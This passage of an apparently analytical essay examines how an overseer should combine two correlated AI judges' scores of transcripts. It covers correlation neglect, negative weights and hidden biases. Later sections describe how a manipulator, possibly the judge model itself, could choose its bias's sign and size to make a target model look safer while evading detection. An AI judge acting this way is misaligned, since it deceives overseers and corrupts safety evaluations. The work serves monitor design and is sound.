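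In the running example, suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the overseer sends a transcript to a human reader only if its true value might plausibly be 7 or more. The combined score is 5. Under assumed independence, the 95% interval runs from about 3.2 to 6.8, so the overseer doesn't send the transcript. The correct interval runs from about 2.8 to 7.2, which includes 7, so the overseer should have sent it. Intervals calculated the overseer's way would miss the true value about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

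The scores can add to the overseer's false confidence. The difference between the two judges' scores has a variance of 2, but it would be 5 if their errors were independent. The overseer therefore sees closer agreement than independence would predict and may mistake it for reliability.

Here are the results of four rules for the running example. For the plain average, the expected variance is what an overseer would calculate if they knew the spreads and assumed the errors were independent.

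| Rule | Weight on judge 1 | Weight on judge 2 | Variance the overseer expects | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Independence weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Best weights | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The plain average is the least accurate, but an overseer who knows the spreads can see that it is a bad choice. The independence weights are more misleading, because the overseer calculates that they are the most accurate of the four.

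### Whether people discount shared information

People who combine sources without a formula often make the same mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by asking participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, of A and B, of A and C, and of A and D. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could use A's estimate to work out the other three from the averages. But averaging the four numbers the second group saw gives A's estimate a weight of five eighths instead of a quarter.

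In one task, the first group saw estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so double counting happened to help. Enke and Zimmermann suggest that lucky results like this would make the mistake hard to unlearn even with feedback.

The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of ten tasks, each time in the direction that double counting would produce. Participants had to show beforehand that they could calculate the averages, and they earned more for accurate answers. Those who saw the overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less, close to half of the average variable pay. On a scale from 0 (fully corrects for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it), that group's median was 0.68, against 0.05 in the other group. When payments were tripled,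 people took longer, but the median was still 0.65. Most participants scored near 0 or 1, so the typical person either noticed the problem or missed it entirely.

The mistake depended on how the information was presented. It disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages. It came back when participants got four messages built from the same two computers' estimates, although the calculation was no harder. Showing participants both arrangements and telling them to pay attention to which one applied reduced the mistake considerably. Enke and Zimmermann also report a weaker mistake, with a median of 0.39, in a repeat of the main experiment with a slightly altered design.

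The result for two messages does not show that an overseer with only two judges would combine their judgments correctly. One of the two messages was already the average of both estimates, so participants could get the right answer by copying it. They also knew exactly how the messages overlapped, which an overseer has to find out.

*Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) reports a later experiment that is closer to the case of the judges. Participants predicted a company's earnings from ten forecasts. Each forecast equaled the true value plus its own noise, and the forecasts in some groups also shared noise. In the condition with the strongest correlation, independent forecasts had a variance of 500, while correlated ones had a variance of 265, of which 250 was shared. With five forecasts of each sort, the correlated group should get a weight of about 0.28, but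 someone who ignored the correlation would give it 0.65. Participants gave too much weight to strongly and moderately correlated forecasts, but too little to weakly correlated ones, which correlation neglect alone can't explain.

Hossain and Okui's explanation is that people neglect correlation almost completely and also misjudge variance, treating forecasts as more precise than they are and underestimating how much averaging helps. They found both mistakes again in the journal version (2024). The two mistakes can push the weights in opposite directions, which makes it harder to predict what an overseer relying on intuition will do.

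Some people use equal weights instead. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave participants pairs of investment problems that offered the same possible returns through assets with different correlations. A consistent investor would choose the same returns in both problems, but participants' choices differed greatly between them. Eyster and Weizsäcker found evidence that participants treated correlated assets as independent and that they split their money evenly between the assets.

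In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), participants valued a lottery after seeing results from it and from another lottery. They knew whether the two were independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. The experiment tested for a form of correlation neglect in which people judge a lottery by its resemblance to past cases, and found no sign of it. But Bayesian reasoning couldn't explain the valuations when the correlation was negative.

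The evidence from professionals is more worrying for an overseer, because nobody tells professionals how much their sources overlap. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate still. The radiologists moved towards the predictions, but on average their accuracy didn't improve. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the system was uncertain. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI system too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own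 reading, even though both came partly from the same image.

### The case for equal weights

The best reason to use a plain average is that it needs no estimates, so bad estimates can't make it less accurate. In forecasting practice, it is often more accurate than a weighted average with estimated weights. Clemen and Winkler compared ways of combining four econometric models' forecasts of US gross national product from 1971 to 1982. The models' errors had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, so ignoring correlation should have made the combined forecasts much less accurate. Yet the plain average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower, on average, than weights based on all the estimated variances and correlations. For weights that ignored the correlations, the reduction was 17.4%. The weights that used the correlations did worse because they were unstable, and this instability increases as correlations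 rise.

Elliott found something similar in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists. He examined forecasts of US economic growth from all 9,015 groups of three forecasters with enough quarters in common. He estimated the best weights on the first two thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The plain average beat the estimated weights in more than half the groups.

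Elliott also showed that the plain average is exactly the best combination when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. For two judges, the row sums are s1² plus the covariance and s2² plus the covariance, so they match when the spreads are equal. The forecasters in the survey came close to meeting this condition. Their errors were strongly correlated, but most pairs had similar variances, probably because poor forecasters tend to drop out. Clemen and Winkler also recommend equal weights when the forecasters are "all in the same 'league'".

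These comparisons show that equal weights can beat badly estimated ones, but not that an average beats its best member. Clemen and Winkler tested eight combinations of variable and forecasting horizon, and the average had a lower mean squared error than the best single model in only two. In the other six, a model from the firm Data Resources was more accurate alone. This isn't surprising when errors are so highly correlated. If two sources have a correlation of 0.9, the plain average is worse than the better source when the other's error spread is more than about 5% larger. However, nobody could have been sure in advance that Data Resources would do best, and the average was never far behind.

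An overseer who has no idea which judge is better should also prefer the average. In the running example, picking a judge at random gives an expected mean squared error of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, while the average gives 2.0. The average does better than a random pick for any two unbiased judges, unless their errors are always identical. If the overseer can pick the more precise judge with probability p, the expected error is p + 4(1 − p), so picking one judge beats averaging once p is above two thirds.

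## A judge with an undisclosed bias

So far neither judge has been biased. Now suppose that one of them is, and that the overseer doesn't know. The bias might come from tampering, from a developer who tuned a judge to go easy on the company's own models, or from an accident of training. The arithmetic is the same in every case. The overseer keeps using the weights that would be best without a bias, and every combined score is off by

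w1b1 + w2b2

In the running example, the conclusion's bias is 1.25b1 − 0.25b2. A bias in judge 1 therefore shifts the conclusion by 1.25 times its size, and a bias in judge 2 shifts it in the opposite direction.

### How a bias can backfire

Brody and Yuasa (2025), in *How fake news can turn against its spreader*, worked out the reversal for disinformation. In their model, a receiver such as a voter gets two messages about an unknown quantity X:

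message 1 = σ1X + ε1

message 2 = σ2X + ε2 + f

σ1 and σ2 are signal strengths, so a higher σ means a more precise message. The noise terms ε1 and ε2 are normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread, which can be set to 1, and their correlation is ρ. The last term, f, is the disinformation, a constant that someone has added to message 2. The receiver knows both signal strengths and the correlation, and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but doesn't know that f exists.

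The derivation starts by splitting the noise in message 2 into a part that follows the noise in message 1 and a part of its own:

ε2 = ρε1 + √(1 − ρ²) ε′

where ε′ is independent of ε1 and also has a spread of 1. Subtracting ρ times message 1 from message 2 removes the common part:

message 2 − ρ × message 1 = (σ2 − ρσ1)X + √(1 − ρ²) ε′ + f

The receiver can reconstruct message 2 from message 1 and the remainder, so using the remainder instead of message 2 loses no information. The remainder's noise is independent of the noise in message 1, so it is separate evidence about X. But if σ2 < ρσ1, the coefficient of X in the remainder is negative, and a high remainder is evidence that X is low. In that case, a positive f raises the remainder and lowers the receiver's estimate of X.

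To find the size of the effect, weight each piece of evidence by its signal strength divided by its noise variance. The receiver's estimate of X then shifts by

f(σ2 − ρσ1) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

The denominator is positive, so the direction depends only on whether σ2 is above or below ρσ1. For a bias in message 1, the bracketed term would be σ1 − ρσ2. The two bracketed terms can't both be negative, so at most one source can backfire.

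Dividing a message by its σ turns it into a score. Message 2 becomes X + ε2/σ2 + f/σ2, which is a true value plus noise with a spread of s2 = 1/σ2 plus a bias of b2 = f/σ2. Putting these into the shift and multiplying top and bottom by s1²s2² gives

b2(s1² − ρs1s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2ρs1s2) = w2b2

The condition σ2 < ρσ1 becomes ρ > s1/s2, which is the condition for judge 2's best weight to be negative. It holds in the running example, where σ1 is 1, σ2 is 0.5 and ρσ1 is 0.75.

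Brody and Yuasa also explain the reversal in words, and their reasoning applies to the two judges. Suppose a transcript's true value is 5 and neither judge's score is noisy, but judge 2 has a hidden bias of +2. Judge 1 scores the transcript 5 and judge 2 scores it 7. The overseer then reasons as follows.

1. Judge 2's score is high and judge 1's isn't.
2. Judge 1 is the more precise judge, so if the true value were high, judge 1 would probably have given a high score too. Judge 2's high score is therefore mostly noise.
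3. The two judges' noise tends to go the same way, so judge 1's noise was probably positive as well.
4. Judge 1 gave only a 5 even with positive noise, so the true value is probably below 5.

In the running example, the overseer infers that judge 1 is 0.5 too high and judge 2 is 2.5 too high, and settles on 4.5. Each step would be sound if judge 2 were unbiased.

In the simulations, X was one of five options numbered 1 to 5, the correct one was 3, and the receiver initially considered all five equally likely. Brody and Yuasa fixed σ2 at 0.25 and ρ at 0.5 and ran 100,000 trials at each of four signal strengths for the honest message. The table gives the shift the formula implies for f = 1, or a bias of +4 in score terms.

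| Signal strength of honest message (σ1) | Its error spread (s1) | Weight on biased message | Shift in estimate of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 | +2.00 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| 1.00 | 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

The reversed effect is much weaker than the intended one. For a given correlation ρ, the share of the bias that comes through reversed is largest at one ratio of the two spreads, where it equals ½(1/√(1 − ρ²) − 1). This maximum is 8% at a correlation of 0.5, 26% at 0.75 and 65% at 0.9. The running example, at 25%, is close to the maximum for its correlation.

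A reversed bias can still cause errors. Brody and Yuasa doubled disinformation that favoured the high-numbered options and let the messages accumulate over time. In the reversed cases, the average receiver settled on option 2, although the correct answer was 3. A much stronger honest message would have shrunk the shift and led receivers to the correct option. For an overseer, this means that someone who tampers with judge 2 to make a target model look safe may instead produce a false alarm, which is still a mistake, though perhaps a less dangerous one.

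The reversal is a theorem about a model. Brody and Yuasa illustrated it with simulated receivers but did not test it on people or AI judges. The theorem requires positively correlated noise, which they believe is typical, though "without empirical or scientific evidence". They reason that noise comes from the channel that carries the messages, so a broadcaster who reports both sides of a story will tend to blur both in the same way. The assumption of positive correlation has better support for AI judges, since Kim and colleagues and *SynthAVE* both measured positive error correlations.

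The premise that the receiver knows the correlation and uses it correctly is harder to meet. A receiver who assumes independence gives message 2 a positive weight whatever the true correlation, so the disinformation works as its spreader intended. Brody and Yuasa argue that their conclusions hold despite several ways in which people appear to depart from Bayes' rule, such as the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone). But correlation neglect of the kind Enke and Zimmermann found would remove the reversal. A plain average of the two judges' scores would also remove it, because it passes on half of judge 2's bias in its original direction. A judge that knew the weights could choose the sign of its bias to suit them, as the biased player does in Brody's *A game of information* (2026), which the next section discusses.

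With more than two sources, a bias in any one of them still shifts the combined estimate by the bias times that source's weight. In the example from Radchenko and colleagues with weights of 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4, a hidden one-point bias would shift the combined forecast by 1.6 points if it were in the most precise forecast, and by −0.2 or −0.4 points if it were in one of the others.

### A bias in one judge

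If someone tunes judge 2 to score every transcript half a point lower (b2 = −0.5), the combined score in the running example rises by 0.125. Most overseers would never notice a change this small.

If judge 2 has a larger bias, +2, on the eight transcripts, every combined score falls by 0.5. This helps on A, B, C and D, where the combined score was too high, but makes the error worse on the other four, where it was already too low. The average squared error rises from 0.875 to 1.125, so reversing the direction of the bias does not protect the conclusion from it.

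Now suppose that judge 2 is honest and someone tunes judge 1 half a point lower instead. Because judge 2 has a negative weight, including it increases the error in the combined score. The gap between judge 2's score and judge 1's grows by 0.5. The overseer takes a wider gap as a sign that both judges are too high and subtracts a quarter of the increase, 0.125, on top of judge 1's drop of 0.5. The combined score ends up 0.625 too low. Tampering with judge 1 to make a target model look safe therefore has a larger effect when the overseer has added an honest second judge than when judge 1 works alone.

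The amplification and the reversal always occur together because the weights sum to one. If judge 2's weight is −0.25, judge 1's must be 1.25. When judge 2's weight is positive, judge 1's is below one, so adding the second judge reduces the effect of the first judge's bias, as the overseer would hope.

### How much hidden bias the pair can tolerate

At the best weights the variance of the combined score is s1² − w2²D, where D is the variance of the difference between the two judges' errors. Adding the squared bias gives the pair's mean squared error when only judge 2 is biased:

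s1² − w2²D + w2²b2² = s1² + w2²(b2² − D)

This exceeds s1², the error of judge 1 alone, when b2² is greater than D. In the running example D is 2, so the pair is worse than judge 1 alone once judge 2's hidden bias exceeds √2 (about 1.41) points in either direction.

The size of the weight doesn't affect this break-even point. A larger weight on judge 2's scores, positive or negative, adds useful information and bias in the same proportion. The break-even point is the standard deviation of the difference between the judges' scores, which an overseer can estimate without any labels. If the two judges typically differ by a point or two, the second judge is still worth using unless its hidden bias is about that large or larger.

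By this measure, the receiver would have done better to ignore the biased message in both of Brody and Yuasa's reversed cases, even though the disinformation backfired. At σ1 = 1, the variance of the difference is 13 and the squared bias is 16. If we leave out the receiver's prior beliefs, the mean squared error is 1.02 with both messages and 1.00 with the honest message alone.

If only judge 1 is biased, the comparison changes, because judge 1 alone is biased too. Its mean squared error is 1 + b1², and the pair's is 0.875 + 1.25²b1², or 0.875 + 1.5625b1². The pair is worse when 0.5625b1² exceeds 0.125, which happens once |b1| is above 0.47. In general, when w2 is negative, the break-even point is at

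b1² = D|w2| / (2 + |w2|)

The pair is therefore about three times as sensitive to a hidden bias in judge 1 as to one in judge 2. The next table shows how the break-even points depend on the correlation when s1 = 1 and s2 = 2.

| Error correlation ρ | Weight on judge 1 | Weight on judge 2 | Pair is worse than judge 1 if only judge 2 is biased and \|b2\| exceeds | Pair is worse than judge 1 if only judge 1 is biased and \|b1\| exceeds |
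|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.24 | never worse |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 2.00 | never worse |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | no difference | no difference |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 1.61 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 1.18 | 0.56 |

When the correlation is just above 0.5, even a slight bias in judge 1 can outweigh the gain from combining the judges. Judge 2's weight is then small and negative. The gain depends on the square of that weight, while the amplification of judge 1's bias is roughly proportional to the weight itself, so the gain shrinks faster as the weight approaches zero. Any loss from combining the judges is also tiny in this range.

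These break-even points apply to the error on a single transcript. Averaging over many transcripts reduces the noise but not the bias, so much smaller biases matter, as the section on safety evaluation shows.

A hidden bias can also change which way of combining the judges is most accurate. Here are the mean squared errors in the running example for the four rules from the previous section.

| Rule | No bias | Only judge 1 biased, b1 = 1 | Only judge 2 biased, b2 = 1 | Both biased, b1 = b2 = 1 |
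|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 alone | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Plain average | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Independence weights (0.8 and 0.2) | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.32 | 2.28 |
| Best weights (1.25 and −0.25) | 0.875 | 2.44 | 0.94 | 1.875 |

The weights that work best when judge 1 is unbiased are the worst of the four when it scores a point too high or too low. The independence weights then do best. If judge 1's bias exceeds about 1.36 points, the plain average has the lowest error because it halves the bias. A negative weight on judge 2 is therefore sensible only if the overseer has good reason to think judge 1 is close to unbiased. An overseer who mainly wants a safeguard against a hidden bias in judge 1 needs a positive weight on judge 2, which makes the combined score noisier.

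### A bias that both judges share

If both judges have the same bias b, the combined score has a bias of w1b + w2b, which equals b because the weights sum to one. The last column of the table shows that a shared bias of one point adds 1 to the mean squared error of every rule, so their order doesn't change. The best weights still give an error 0.125 lower than judge 1 alone, but both are now much less accurate.

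When the biases differ, it helps to write the combined bias as

b1 + w2(b2 − b1)

The overseer's choice of weight affects only the second part, which depends on the difference between the biases. For the two judges that Ahlqvist and colleagues used, whose biases were −0.15 and −0.72, weights of 1.25 and −0.25 would have brought the combined bias to about −0.01, but only because one judge's bias was nearly five times the other's. If both had scored 0.72 too low, the combined score would also have been 0.72 too low under any weights summing to one, and adding a third judge with the same bias would not have changed that.

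The overseer also can't detect a shared bias from the data, because it cancels out of the gap between the two scores and doesn't change the spread of that gap or the correlation between the scores. For example, when Ahlqvist and colleagues switched to scoring many qualities in a single call, both judges became more lenient by almost the same amount. Opus 5's bias moved by −0.87 points and GPT-5.4's by −0.86. The average gap between the two judges was 1.79 points before the change and 1.78 after it, so an overseer who monitored only the gap would have missed the shift.

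### What changes when the overseer knows about the bias

An overseer who knows the size and direction of a judge's bias can subtract it from that judge's scores before combining them. The mean squared error in the running example then returns to 0.875. Brody and Yuasa make the same point about a receiver who knows f and discards it.

An alternative is to leave the biases in and choose weights that allow for them. Radchenko and colleagues give the formula, which in this notation is

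w2 = (s1² − ρs1s2 + b1² − b1b2) / (D + (b1 − b2)²)

They point out that negative weights become more common when both sources are biased in the same direction, and can occur even when the noise is uncorrelated. For example, with b1 = 1 and b2 = 3, judge 2's best weight is −0.11 at a correlation of zero. At the running example's correlation it is −0.42, and judge 2's larger bias cancels most of judge 1's. The mean squared error is then 0.96, which is still higher than the error after subtracting both biases.

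More often the overseer suspects a bias without knowing its size or direction. Suppose they think judge 2's bias is as likely to be positive as negative, and describe their uncertainty about it with a variance of τ². For a single transcript, such a bias acts like extra noise. Brody (2022), in *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians*, makes the corresponding point about disinformation: if it has no tendency in either direction, its effect is the same as a weaker signal, and it slows people down without steering them. Judge 2's variance rises from s2² to s2² + τ², and its covariance with judge 1 stays the same, so

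w2 = (s1² − ρs1s2) / (D + τ²)

With τ² = 2, judge 2's weight shrinks from −0.5/2 = −0.25 to −0.5/4 = −0.125. The expected mean squared error is 0.94, so the gain over judge 1 alone is half what it would be if judge 2 were known to be unbiased. If the overseer kept the old weight of −0.25, there would be no gain, because 2 is the break-even value of b2². A larger τ² moves the weight closer to zero but never changes its sign.

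Suspecting judge 1 of bias has a stronger effect. It adds τ² to s1² in the numerator as well, which can make judge 2's weight positive.

| Variance of the suspected bias (τ²) | Judge 2's best weight if the overseer suspects judge 2 | Judge 2's best weight if the overseer suspects judge 1 | Judge 2's best weight if the overseer suspects a bias common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
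| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.125 | 0.375 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.08 | 0.58 | −0.25 |

At τ² = 0.5, where the overseer thinks judge 1 could easily be off by about 0.7 points, the best weight on judge 2 is zero. Above that value, judge 2 is more useful as independent evidence about the transcript than as a guide to judge 1's noise. If the overseer suspects a bias that both judges share, the best weights stay the same because no weights can reduce it, but the overseer should add τ² to the variance they report.

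Knowing that a bias might be present can help people correct for it, but can also lead them to correct for it when it is absent. Brody and Meier (2018), in *How to model fake news*, simulated a referendum with three kinds of voter, each following a single stream of news. One kind didn't know that false stories existed, another knew that one might appear but not when, and the third could identify false stories and disregard them. In one simulated run, a false story moved support among the unaware voters by a little over two percentage points, enough to turn a majority for "no" into a majority for "yes". The voters who knew only that a story might appear corrected for most of its effect, but their estimates were off before it appeared because they were already correcting for it.

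Brody and Meier conclude that knowing false stories may be in circulation removes most of their effect. But their wary voters also knew which way a false story would push, how strong it would be and how its release time was distributed. The only thing they didn't know was the release time itself. An overseer who merely suspects that a judge is biased knows much less.

The overseer can also overcorrect. Subtracting a bias of +1 from judge 2's score when there is none introduces a bias of −1 in that score and shifts the combined score by +0.25. The same mistake with judge 1 shifts the combined score by −1.25. A reasonable compromise is to subtract the expected bias and treat the remaining uncertainty about it as extra variance.

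### What a persistent gap reveals

The overseer can estimate the difference between the judges' biases from the scores alone, because the average gap between judge 2's score and judge 1's approaches b2 − b1 over many transcripts. In the running example, the gap on one transcript has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the average over n transcripts has a standard error of 1.41/√n. A bias of 1.41 in judge 2, the break-even point, would be two standard errors from zero after four transcripts, while a bias of 0.47 in judge 1 would take 36 transcripts to reach that level.

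But the gap doesn't show which judge is biased. If judge 2 scores 0.8 points higher than judge 1 on average, judge 2 might be 0.8 too high, judge 1 might be 0.8 too low, or both might be biased by different amounts. The overseer can still remove the gap by shifting one judge's scores to match the other's. The following table shows the mean squared error under the two simplest explanations. All rows except the last use weights of 1.25 and −0.25.

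| Correction | If judge 2 is 0.8 too high | If judge 1 is 0.8 too low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 1.875 |
| Lower judge 2's scores by 0.8 | 0.875 | 1.515 |
| Raise judge 1's scores by 0.8 | 1.515 | 0.875 |
| Move each judge by 0.4 towards the other | 1.035 | 1.035 |
| Use judge 1 alone, uncorrected | 1.000 | 1.640 |

Lowering judge 2's scores to match judge 1's is better than doing nothing under either explanation. It also restores the guarantee that adding a second judge can't make the conclusion less accurate. Once the gap is gone, both judges have the bias b1, so their weighted average has it too. The mean squared error is then 0.875 + b1², which is always 0.125 less than judge 1's 1 + b1². The overseer has to estimate the gap, but if they use ten earlier transcripts, the error in the estimate reduces the gain by only about a tenth.

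The break-even points above therefore matter most to an overseer who has scored too few transcripts to estimate the gap, or who hasn't tried to estimate it. They also matter when the bias varies. If someone changes judge 2 after the overseer measures the gap, or if judge 2 is lenient only on a certain kind of transcript, a correction based on the old average won't remove the bias.

Adjusting judge 2's scores to match judge 1's leaves judge 1's bias in place. If the overseer has no idea which judge is causing the gap, shifting each judge's scores by half the gap towards the other's gives a lower expected error than adjusting only one judge. To find out which judge is causing it, the overseer needs true values for some of the transcripts. Judge 1's errors have a standard deviation of 1, so its average error over 25 accurately labelled transcripts has a standard error of 0.2. A bias of 0.8 would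 be four standard errors from zero.

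## A biased judge that anticipates the weights

The reversal protects an overseer only against someone who doesn't expect it. If the person biasing judge 2 knows that its weight is −0.25 and wants to raise the conclusion, they can tune the judge to score too low. An AI judge with an aim of its own could do the same if it could work out its weight. Below, "the manipulator" means whoever chooses the bias, whether a person or the judge model itself.

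### A game between two sources

Brody studies this kind of anticipation in *A game of information*. Two players, A and B, send messages to a receiver about a quantity X that is either 0 or 1. The messages and the receiver are like those in Brody and Yuasa's model, except that the messages build up over time and each player picks a signal strength (σA or σB) between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. A wins if, on a set date T, the receiver thinks X = 0 is more likely than X = 1. Otherwise B wins.

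As long as neither player adds disinformation, they can affect the result only through how much the receiver learns. The two messages together are worth a single message with signal strength σ, where

σ² = (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the receiver initially favors A, with a prior probability p above one half that X = 0. New information could change that, so A wants σ to be low and B wants it to be high. The equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own, depends on the correlation.

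- When ρ is negative, A sends pure noise (σA = 0) and B sends the clearest message it can (σB = 1).
- When ρ is between 0 and 0.71 (1/√2), B again chooses 1, but A chooses σA = ρ.
- When ρ is above 0.71, Brody has A choose 1/(2ρ), while B chooses 1 with probability 1/(2ρ²) and 0 otherwise.

In the second case, pure noise from A would help the receiver subtract some of the noise in B's message. At ρ = 0.5, this would raise σ² to 1.33. By including just enough signal, A reduces its own weight to zero and σ² to 1, the value for B's message alone. This happens at ρ = s1/s2, the same point at which a second judge adds nothing. A source that wants an overseer to learn as little as possible should therefore include that much signal rather than send pure noise.

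The third result is wrong if the players want to win, as Brody assumes, but it holds if they care about σ itself. At ρ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and T = 1, A wins with probability 0.65 under the proposed strategies, but A could raise this to 0.76 by sending pure noise.

### Flipping the bias

In the second version of the game, B also adds a constant drift μ, between −1 and 1, to its message. A knows about the drift but not its value, and the receiver doesn't know it exists. B wants the receiver to believe that X = 1. The drift moves the receiver's evidence towards X = 1 by an amount proportional to

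μ(σB − ρσA)

B therefore sets μ to 1 if σB is above ρσA and to −1 if it is below, or μ = sgn(σB − ρσA) in Brody's notation. The product is then positive in both cases, so the disinformation has the effect B intends instead of the reverse.

To do this, B has to predict σA. If an honest source can strengthen its message after B has committed to a sign, it can still make the disinformation backfire. Brody's formulas for the signal strengths in this version are unreliable, but the rule doesn't depend on them. At ρ = 0.75, p = 0.6 and T = 1, one formula gives B a probability of 1.009 of choosing σB = 0, which is impossible. At ρ = −0.5, with the same p and T, Brody has A send pure noise, which gives A a 28% chance of winning. A's strongest message would raise that to 36%, because a clear true signal outweighs some of the disinformation.

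In the running example, a manipulator who wants to raise the conclusion by 0.5 needs to give judge 2 a bias of 0.5/(−0.25) = −2, which means it scores every transcript two points too low. If a transcript's true value is 5 and neither score is noisy, judge 1 gives 5, judge 2 gives 3, and the combined score is 1.25 × 5 − 0.25 × 3 = 5.5. To make the target model look half a point safer, judge 2 would have to score it as two points more concerning than it is, so an overseer who examined judge 2 alone might think it was just cautious.

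A bias this large would be hard to hide because the average gap between the judges would be two standard errors from zero after only two transcripts. Shifting judge 2's scores to match judge 1's would remove the gap. The rating scale also limits the bias. On the eight transcripts, a two-point cut would take judge 2's scores on E, F and H below 1. If those scores stopped at 1, the average cut would be 1.5 points and the combined score would rise by 0.375.

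### When the manipulator is unsure of the weight

If the manipulator doesn't know the weight, the expected shift in the conclusion is the bias times the average weight under the manipulator's beliefs. Suppose they think the overseer is equally likely to use the best weights or a plain average, which would give Judge 2 a weight of −0.25 or 0.5. The average weight is 0.125, so a bias of +4 would produce an expected shift of +0.5, but the actual shift would be −1 or +2. If they thought −0.25 was twice as likely as 0.5, the average would be zero and no bias could shift the conclusion in expectation, though a bias would still make it less accurate.

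Uncertainty deters some manipulators more than others. Someone who cares only about the expected shift will choose +4. Someone who wants to land close to a target shift m, and minimises the expected squared miss, will choose a bias of

m × (average weight) / (average squared weight)

With equal odds and m = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.125/0.156 = 0.4, and the expected shift is only 0.05.

### Earning a positive weight

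The manipulator can also change the weight by making judge 2 more accurate. If the correlation stays at 0.75, judge 2's best weight becomes positive once its error spread falls below s1/ρ, which is 1.33.

| Judge 2's error spread | Judge 2's best weight | Bias needed to raise the conclusion by 0.5 | Variance of combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −2 | 0.875 |
| 1.5 | −0.125 | −4 | 0.98 |
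| 1.33 | 0 | impossible | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | +3.2 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | +1.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.875 |

If judge 2 is as precise as judge 1, it can push the conclusion up by scoring one point too high, without flipping anything. The pair's mean squared error is then 0.875 + 0.25 = 1.125, so the overseer would have done better with judge 1 alone.

Bias takes longer to detect in a more useful judge. If the bias shifts the conclusion by m, the average gap reaches two standard errors after about 4 × gain/m² transcripts, where the gain is the reduction in variance from adding an unbiased judge 2.

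### When the receiver knows the sources' motives

Brody's receiver suspects nothing, but economists have also studied receivers who know that their sources have motives and interpret them accordingly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) considers sources that can hide evidence but can't lie about it. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers two experts who both know the truth and can say anything. An AI judge that has to quote the transcript is more like the sources in the first paper, and one that returns only a score is more like the experts in the second.

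| What the sources know and can do | Does a second source with the same interest help? | Does a second source with the opposite interest help? |
|---|---|---|
| Can hide evidence but not lie, share one signal, no cost of disclosing (Kartik and colleagues) | Always | Not for every receiver, because each source discloses less |
| Can hide evidence but not lie, have separate signals, no cost of disclosing (Kartik and colleagues) | Always | Always |
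| The same, but disclosing is costly (Kartik and colleagues) | Sometimes hurts | Sometimes hurts |
| Can say anything, both know the truth (Krishna and Morgan) | Never | Yes, unless both are extremists |

The first row is the extreme case of correlated sources. There is only one signal, and each source either sees it or learns nothing. If both sources want the receiver to believe that X is high and each has a 50% chance of seeing the signal, they act like one source with a 75% chance. Silence then looks more suspicious, so each source discloses more. If the second source instead wants the receiver to believe that X is low, its silence might mean that it is hiding evidence of a high X. Silence from both sources then hurts the first source less, so it can hide more, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Some receivers would do better with either source alone than with both.

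Opposed sources can also do harm when their signals are separate but disclosure is costly. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, a single source discloses the two most favourable of its four possible signals. When the receiver adds an opposed source, each discloses only its most favourable signal, and the receiver's expected squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. Each source expects the other's message to undo part of the harm that silence does to its case, so it gains less by disclosing. If hiding evidence is costly instead, for instance because of fines, the effect reverses and a second source always helps.

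When advice can't be verified, experts with opposed biases are useful because they can expose each other's exaggerations. Two experts who exaggerate in the same direction don't provide this check, and Krishna and Morgan find that the receiver might as well consult only the less biased one. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a chance to rebut each other can lead opposed experts to reveal everything.

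In *Value of Information in Games with Multiple Strategic Information Providers* (Velicheti, Bastopcu and Başar, 2023), the sources commit to reporting policies in advance, and the receiver does better when they compete than when they cooperate.

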